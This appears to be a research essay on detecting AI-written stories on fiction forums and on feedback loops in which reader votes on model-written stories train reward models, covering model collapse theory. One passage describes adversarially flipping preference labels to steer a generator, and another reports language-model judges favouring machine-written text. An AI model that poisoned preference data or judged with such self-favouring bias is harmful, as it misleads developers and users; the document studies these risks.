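Grouping stories by account makes a detector's results more informative. Suppose the detector catches 80% of AI-written stories and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones. If each account has five stories and the researcher requires at least two flags, the rule catches over 99% of accounts that post only AI-written stories. It would wrongly catch about 0.4% of human writers if the detector's errors were independent. The true figure would be higher because someone whose plain style triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again.

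### Testing the detector on old stories

Before running a detector on recent stories, a researcher should measure its false positive rate on stories posted on the same forum before 2022. With 10,000 old stories, a measured rate of 2% has a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points.

The corpus by Fan and colleagues is an obvious source of human-written stories for testing detectors. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026), which uses it as a human baseline, lists 272,600 training stories, 15,620 validation stories and 15,138 test stories. But the corpus has been public since 2018, and developers of commercial detectors may have trained on it, which would make their detectors look more accurate than they are on unfamiliar stories. Stories posted between 2019 and 2021 are safer, since a corpus published in 2018 can't include them.

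Old stories may also understate the current false positive rate if human writers have picked up habits from chatbots. Researchers could test this on commissioned stories with typing records, although paid participants may not write like forum members. They should measure the true positive rate separately, on stories that current chatbots write from the forum's prompts, including some that a person has edited.

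The researcher then runs the detector on the recent stories, with the same settings for winners and losers. Another of Spangher and colleagues' datasets shows the problem with treating the two groups differently. The team first downloaded the Wigleaf Top 50 stories from live websites and the runners-up from an archive. Traces of the source alone predicted which stories the editors had picked, with a score of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.50 when the team took both groups from the archive. Screening only the high-scoring stories for AI text could leave a similar trace.

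### What the screen keeps and discards

Suppose 5% of 10,000 recent stories are AI-written, and a detector has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. It flags 400 of the 500 AI-written stories and 190 of the 9,500 human-written ones. If a researcher discards all 590 flagged stories, 32% of the discarded stories will be human-written. Of the 9,410 stories that remain, 100 (1.1%) will be AI-written.

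The balance depends heavily on prevalence. These figures, also calculated here, use the same detector:

| AI-written before screening | Human-written share of discarded stories | AI-written share of kept stories |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 32% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 9% | 4.9% |

At 1% prevalence, most of the discarded stories are human-written, and there was little contamination to remove. At 20%, nearly all the discarded stories are AI-written, but the remaining data is about as contaminated as an unscreened forum with 5% prevalence. An 80% detection rate may also be optimistic for r/WritingPrompts, where moderators have already removed the AI-written stories that are easiest to detect. If the detection rate were 50% and prevalence were 5%, 43% of the discarded stories would be human-written and 2.6% of the kept ones would be AI-written.

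Screening removes a larger share of pairs than of stories, because a pair is lost if either of its stories is discarded. If stories are paired at random, discarding 5.9% of them removes 11.5% of pairs. Nearly a third of the lost pairs contain two human-written stories, but the share of pairs with at least one AI-written story falls from 9.8% to 2.1%.

### The writers a screen discards

Screening with detectors that work from word probabilities will wrongly discard a disproportionate number of second-language writers and writers of conventional genre fiction. Originality.ai's results for the all-time top posts on r/nosleep suggest that polished writers may also be at risk.

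Removing these writers' stories changes what a reward model learns. If the detector tends to flag plain prose, the model trains on fewer pairs in which a plainly written story won, and may undervalue plain writing. A false positive on a popular story also removes every pair that includes it, about six and a half pairs on average for a winning story in StoryER.

A researcher can check for much of this before screening the data by comparing the detector's false positive rates on old stories of different lengths, genres and Scores. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of the low-scoring stories and 5% of the high-scoring ones, it is partly detecting popular writing, and a different detector would be better.

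Instead of deleting flagged stories, a dataset can keep them and include the detector's score for each, so that users can choose their own cutoff or give doubtful pairs less weight in training. The published version should leave out usernames, because a list of flagged accounts in the example would be wrong about one story in three, and a writer on Archive of Our Own received death threats over stronger evidence.

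### Reporting flagged pairs separately

For a test set, the last step is to report a model's accuracy separately for pairs with a flagged story and pairs without one. This keeps every pair in the test set and shows readers whether the overall accuracy depends on the flagged stories.

If LitBench paired stories at random, a screen like the one in the example would flag a story in about 280 of the 2,480 pairs in its test set. Accuracy near 78% would have a margin of error of about 5 points on those pairs and under 2 points on the rest, so only a fairly large difference in accuracy between the two groups would be convincing. If the model did much worse on the flagged pairs, it might be misjudging AI-written stories, or the votes on them might be noisier. If it did much better, it might be relying on a shortcut such as recognising chatbot prose.

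The flagged pairs can also be used to estimate how often voters prefer AI-written stories. Suppose the flagged story wins 57% of pairs with exactly one flagged story. About a third of these flagged stories are really human-written, and if those win half their pairs, the AI-written ones must win about 60%. This estimate needs pairs built without the posting-order rule, which would distort the win rate.

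## What happens when models are trained on votes for model-written stories

A reward model trained on contaminated votes can shape a new writing model. Users may then post that model's stories to the same forums, where readers vote again. If this loop ran long enough, a small preference in the first votes could determine the style of much generated fiction.

### Evidence for each link

The loop has six steps. Someone posts a model's story, readers vote on it, and a researcher or company collects the votes. Someone then trains a reward model on those votes, a new writing model is trained to score well with the reward model, and its users post what it writes. The evidence for the first two steps is reasonable. People post AI-written stories even where moderators ban them, and AI-written text sometimes does well in votes, although the vote data comes from forums on other subjects.

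Fein and colleagues and Spangher and colleagues both collected votes on stories posted after ChatGPT's release. Spangher and colleagues also trained models on the votes they collected, so votes on AI-written stories may already have influenced a model of readers' taste.

The evidence does not cover training a writing model against such a reward model. Fein and colleagues used theirs to rank finished drafts, which left the writing models unchanged. Two projects from 2026 train story models on r/WritingPrompts data, but neither uses votes as the reward. *Right in the Right Way* trains its model to imitate human stories with high Scores and uses Google's Gemini to judge what the model writes. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) filters the 2018 corpus by Score and uses 3,000 of its prompts for reinforcement learning, with a reward that comes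 from a language model and some automatic checks.

The second project's forum data is from 2018, so it cannot be used to train a new model on votes for chatbot stories. The stories in *Right in the Right Way* are undated, and LitBench's reward model mostly reflects readers' opinions of human writing.

No published work appears to have traced a forum story back to a model trained on forum votes. The hidden Claude label on Archive of Our Own can show which chatbot a passage came from, but not what data the chatbot was trained on.

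Image generation provides a closer example. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes how the image generator Midjourney offers a user four pictures for each request. The user picks one to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects only the enlarged pictures. The same system produces the candidates and records people's choices, and anyone can train on the resulting dataset.

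### Reddit's data licences

Reddit sells AI companies access to its content. It announced a deal with Google in February 2024, reportedly worth about $60 million a year, and one with OpenAI in May 2024. Both deals include Reddit's data interface, which supplies posts in a structured form. Fein and colleagues collected their test stories and vote counts through Reddit's public interface, so a company with a licence could probably assemble a similar dataset much faster.

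The licences make the data easy to collect, but they don't show that either company has trained a model on votes for fiction, and there seems to be no public account of one doing so. Reddit's posts are also useful for answering questions and for search, which are more obvious reasons to pay for them. The terms may have changed since 2024.

Models can learn from earlier models' writing even if nobody collects votes, because developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, which can include forum posts. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with 11.6% on the most connected ones. A developer who favours well-linked sites would therefore collect less of this text.

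### Model collapse, without any selection

Researchers first studied the effects of training models on model-written text that nobody had selected. In the best-known experiment, Shumailov and colleagues trained each new model on the previous one's output. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that this causes "irreversible defects", in which rare events in the original data vanish and the model's behaviour narrows. Researchers call this model collapse.

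Chance alone can make models trained on model-written text lose rare words. Suppose a word appears once in a collection of human stories, and a model that has learned how often each word appears writes a new collection of the same length. The word has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the new collection, and if it doesn't, a model trained only on that collection can't learn it. A word that originally appeared ten times has about a 0.005% chance of vanishing in the first round. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the time before a word is lost is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original collection. In fiction, unusual words, and perhaps unusual plots and voices, would therefore disappear first.

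*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, challenges the assumption that each generation of data replaces the last. In their experiments, collapse no longer occurred when they added synthetic text to the human text instead of replacing it. If each round adds as much model-written text as there was human text to begin with, the human share falls to a half, then a third, and to 9% after ten rounds. But the human stories remain, so their rare words never disappear from the data.

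Other theoretical work is less reassuring. *Context Collapse* describes strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Both results can be true, since a model can avoid getting worse from round to round and still gain nothing from more data. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Barzilai and Shamir in which stability depends on the original sample of real data continuing to grow. That would be a problem for fiction, because the supply of stories that are almost certainly human-written stopped growing in November 2022.

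### What selection by readers changes

In Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, nobody chose which texts the next model would learn from, but on a forum, readers do. Ferbach and colleagues analyzed how such choices affect models over many rounds of training. In their theory, a model produces $K$ candidates and a user picks one, with a higher chance of picking a candidate they like more. The next model learns only from the picks. With two candidates, the user's choice follows the Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models use.

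When $K$ is large, the share of any text $x$ in the model's output changes in each round according to

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Here $p_t(x)$ is the text's share in round $t$, and $r(x)$ is its reward, a number that measures how much users like it. The denominator is the average of $e^r$ over everything the model currently writes. Texts that users like more than average become more common, and the rest become rarer.

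The researchers proved that the average of $e^r$ rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, which measures how much the model's texts differ in how well users like them. The loop therefore raises the average by reducing the variety of the texts. It stops when the model writes only texts with the highest reward and none that users liked even slightly less.

This limit is closely related to reinforcement learning with a penalty that keeps the writing model near its starting point. Ferbach and colleagues show that $t$ rounds of selection are equivalent to one round of reinforcement learning with a penalty of $1/t$. After ten rounds, the equivalent penalty is a tenth as strong as after one, even though nobody chose to weaken it.

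They tested the theory on small artificial datasets and on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. An image generator produced 50,000 pictures per round, and a simulated user who preferred aeroplanes selected 2,500 of them for retraining. Over ten rounds, the generator collapsed towards aeroplanes. In another test, the simulated user preferred pictures that an image classifier could categorise confidently, whatever the category. The categories still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A preference for "clear" stories could similarly crowd out a genre that nobody dislikes.

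### An example with two styles

Suppose stories come in only two styles, AI and human, and 10% of a model's stories are in the AI style. Readers slightly prefer the AI style, choosing it about 60% of the time when comparing one story in each style. This corresponds to giving each AI-style story $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.49, times the weight of a human-style story.

In the first round, the AI style's weight is 0.10 × 1.49 = 0.149 and the human style's is 0.90. The AI style's new share is 0.149 ÷ 1.049, or about 14%. The next two rounds raise it to 20% and 27%. It passes 50% in the sixth round and reaches 86% by the tenth, although readers would still pick the human-style story 40% of the time.

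That calculation assumes that readers choose among many candidates. An r/WritingPrompts prompt has an average of 2.8 stories, so the version with $K = 2$ is closer to the forum. With two candidates, the AI style's share rises to only 12%, 14% and 16% over the first three rounds, and passes half in the twelfth. The loop is slower with fewer candidates because many comparisons are between two stories in the same style, which don't change either style's share.

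Adding human stories to the training data can slow the loop further or reverse it. The table returns to the faster version, with many candidates. The third to fifth rows follow a rule that Ferbach and colleagues also analysed, in which part of each round's training data comes from a fixed source that readers have not selected:

| What the next model learns from | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
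|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the stories readers chose | 14% | 20% | 27% | 100% |
| All earlier data, plus an equal-sized new batch of chosen stories each round | 12% | 14% | 15% | 100%, but more than 200 rounds to pass half |
| One-fifth new human stories, none in the AI style | 11% | 13% | 14% | 39% |
| Half new human stories, none in the AI style | 7% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Half new "human" stories, one-tenth in the AI style | 12% | 14% | 14% | 16% |

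If the new human stories contain no AI style, the AI style dies out once those stories make up more than about a third of each round's data (1 − $e^{-0.4}$, or 33%). Below that, the AI style settles at a steady share. In the last row it never dies out, because some of the stories labelled human are in the AI style. They could be undetected AI-written stories or the work of people who have picked up a chatbot's habits. Screening therefore matters more for the new human stories than for the stories that readers select.

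The second row shows a limit to the reply by Gerstgrasser and colleagues. Keeping all the old data prevents collapse when nobody selects the new text, but only slows the drift when readers consistently favour one style. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggested exploring human filtering of generated text in future work.

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that the loop settles at one outcome if fixed reference data from outside the loop makes up more than $1 - 1/K$ of the training data, where $K$ is the number of stories readers choose among. That threshold is half the data when readers choose between two stories and three-quarters when they choose among four. The loop can settle with much less, as it does in the example.

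Zhao and colleagues found that, without reference data, tiny changes in readers' preferences can completely change the final outcome. The AI style would eventually take over if its advantage were $e^{0.01}$ but disappear if it were $e^{-0.01}$. Even in the first case, it would need about 220 rounds to grow from 10% to half. The instability is mathematically real, but it would take far longer to play out than any forum or chatbot is likely to last in its present form.

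### Several models and manipulated votes

In the example, one model learns from its own output, but a real forum receives stories from several companies' chatbots. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) treats the mixing of training data as an epidemic, in which contaminated data "infects" models that then put more synthetic text into circulation. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) also includes selection by users and studies two models that train on each other's output.

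More selection by users always brings a single model's output closer to what they like, but this may not hold when two models train on each other's output. When users select more of the first model's output, that output changes, which changes what the second model learns and, in turn, the data it supplies to the first. Zhang and colleagues show that this feedback can strengthen, weaken or reverse the original improvement, depending on how the models respond. If two chatbots with different sets of users both fill r/WritingPrompts, votes for one could make the other worse for its own users. With enough real data in both training sets, the system settles at a stable point, though not necessarily one that either group of users would choose.

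People can also select dishonestly. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays users to make bad choices on a rival's platform. They simulated this with CIFAR-10 pictures, using a formula in place of users' taste, and let the attacker reverse the preference labels on 20% of pairs. Honest selection moved the generator towards the categories the simulated users preferred. The generator still produced a reasonable share of those categories when the attacker reversed labels at random, but it mostly produced the categories users liked least when the attacker chose the pairs carefully.

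Adding real pictures gave only partial protection, because it pulled the generator back towards the mix of categories in those pictures, not towards what users wanted. Human stories on a forum would probably also limit how far manipulated votes could move the model, but not recover readers' real preferences.

The attack would be harder with forum votes. One of the simpler methods in the study reverses the pairs with the largest differences in reward. On a forum, those pairs usually have the largest gaps in Score, so reversing one could take hundreds of votes instead of five. The attacker would also need a good model of readers' taste, and there is no evidence that anyone has tried this on a story forum. Such an attack seems more likely on a chatbot's own rating buttons, where one click decides a comparison.

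### Whose taste the loop would optimise

Ferbach and colleagues assume a fixed taste that the training loop gradually approaches. At best, generated fiction will become what voters want, which changes as voters do and may differ from what readers in general want.

In the experiments on short fiction, general readers chose passages from an AI given only instructions about 57% of the time, and trained writers about 27%. If half of a forum's voters judged like the trained writers, AI passages would win 42% of comparisons, and selection would make the AI style rarer. If most writers left and only a tenth of voters judged that way, AI passages would win 54%, and selection would make the style more common. The direction changes when trained writers make up about 23% of voters, so it could reverse without any reader's taste changing. These percentages come from a study of passages, so they only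 illustrate what might happen on r/WritingPrompts.

Each person's taste may also change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule that users' preferences move a little towards whatever the model produces. When the model trains only on selected output, almost any kind of text can come to dominate if it starts out common enough and users already lean towards it. When the training data also includes enough reference data, the outcome is the same wherever the system starts.

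The style that leads early need not be the AI one. When these equations are applied to the two-style example and readers' taste moves a tenth of the way in each round, the AI style rises from 10% to a peak of 24% in the fifth round and then declines. Readers have seen mostly human-style stories, so they come to prefer them before the AI style takes over. If taste moves only a hundredth of the way in each round, the AI style passes half in the sixth round and keeps growing. The result depends on whether readers' taste changes faster than companies retrain their models, and nobody has measured either speed for fiction.

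The assumption that people come to like what they see may also be wrong for AI prose. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that writing with AI changes people's vocabulary and opinions, but fan fiction readers' dislike of chatbot phrases suggests that exposure can put people off a style. If readers tire of a style as it spreads, that would limit the loop.

Disagreement among readers also affects which styles spread. In Zhao and colleagues' theory, raters can have different tastes, and strong enthusiasm counts for more than equally strong dislike. Suppose half the readers are three times as likely to choose a rare style as an ordinary one, and the other half are a third as likely. Its average weight is (3 + 1/3) ÷ 2, or 1.67, so the style spreads quickly. On Reddit, a downvote cancels an upvote, so stories in a style that equal numbers of readers love and hate end up with a Score near zero. A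 loop built on Reddit votes would therefore favour inoffensive stories more than the theory suggests.

A few people's preferences can also influence many models. Ferbach and colleagues note that the pictures in LAION-Aesthetics, a large image collection, were selected with a reward model trained on ratings from a group that lacked diversity, according to the ratings' documentation. Models trained on those pictures inherit that group's preferences. The preferences of r/WritingPrompts voters could spread in the same way if developers used one reward model trained on their votes to filter many other collections of fiction.

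### When language models are the judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges because they cost less than people and answer immediately. If these judges favour machine-written prose, the loop could continue after human readers lose interest in such prose. *AI–AI Bias* (Laurito and colleagues, 2025) found that language models choosing between products, academic papers and films tended to prefer those described by a language model, and did so more often than people did. ReMoDetect reported a similar tendency in a reward model, and Xia and colleagues reported one in reward models judging stories.

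The latest result on stories is evidence against a preference for machine prose. In *Right in the Right Way*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared machine-written stories with high-scoring human ones from r/WritingPrompts. The machine stories won only 2% of the time before reinforcement learning and 22% after training with the project's own method. But they came from a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, and may have been much worse than the human stories. A preference for machine prose could still affect the outcome when the stories are about equally good.

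The same experiment is the clearest evidence that training on a judge's preferences can narrow the range of stories a model writes. When the model was trained only to write stories that Gemini preferred, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. About 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. Adding a reward for stories that passed as human kept the mix of stories much closer to the human one and lowered the win rate only slightly. Strengthening the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model worked less well.

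Readers and language models seem to favor different qualities in stories. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs from LitBench and noticed that the winning stories often had a surprising twist or a good joke, while many of the losing ones felt dry. A training loop based on readers' votes might therefore produce more punchlines, and one based on Gemini's judgments more dread. Still, the best general-purpose judge that Fein and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time, so the preferences of readers and models overlap a good deal. Smaller open models agreed only 56–60% of the time.

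Language models could in principle also vote on forums through automated accounts. If an account used a chatbot to decide which stories to upvote, the chatbot's preferences would enter data that researchers treat as human. Nobody has reported this on a story forum, though it would be hard to detect because the votes could look sincere.

Training with a language model as judge can make stories more varied. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos had a language model identify the genre, style and tone of ten stories written for the same prompt, and rewarded the writing model for covering more genres, styles and tones. A set of ten covered about two of nine genres on average before training and about three and a half afterwards. Human evaluators also rated the trained model's stories as more diverse than those from two competing methods, with no loss of quality.

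### Reasons the loop may be weak

The theory describes a model that learns only from selected output, or from that and one fixed source. Real writing models learn from far more. A collection like LitBench holds tens of thousands of story pairs, while a large language model learns from trillions of words before anyone trains it on preferences. A developer might use a story reward model in one small part of training, or only to choose between drafts.

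Other training signals also dilute the effect of the votes. If forum votes supply a twentieth of the reward and the other signals neither reward nor penalise AI style, the advantage in each round falls from $e^{0.4}$ to $e^{0.02}$, and AI style would need about 110 rounds to grow from 10% to half. But the other signals might also favour AI style, and the total advantage could then be as large as before.

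The loop is also slow. LitBench's training votes are on stories from before 2023, and the paper appeared in 2025. If each round took three years, the three rounds that raise the AI style from 10% to 27% would take nine years, and readers, forums and chatbots would all have changed by then. A company with a data licence could retrain on recent votes much more often, perhaps every few months.

Most of the evidence for narrowing also comes from pictures or mathematics. Ferbach and colleagues did not test text, and Wei, Xie and colleagues tested only short news texts with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Nobody has run several rounds of selection on stories with real readers. Such an experiment would be affordable, since it needs only a small writing model, a few hundred prompts and paid readers. It could measure how fast a style spreads and whether readers grow tired of it.

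A chatbot company also hardly needs a forum to create a feedback loop. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers, both written by a model, and asks which is better. This loop has fewer steps than one through Reddit, gives the company far more votes, and need not include any human-written stories.
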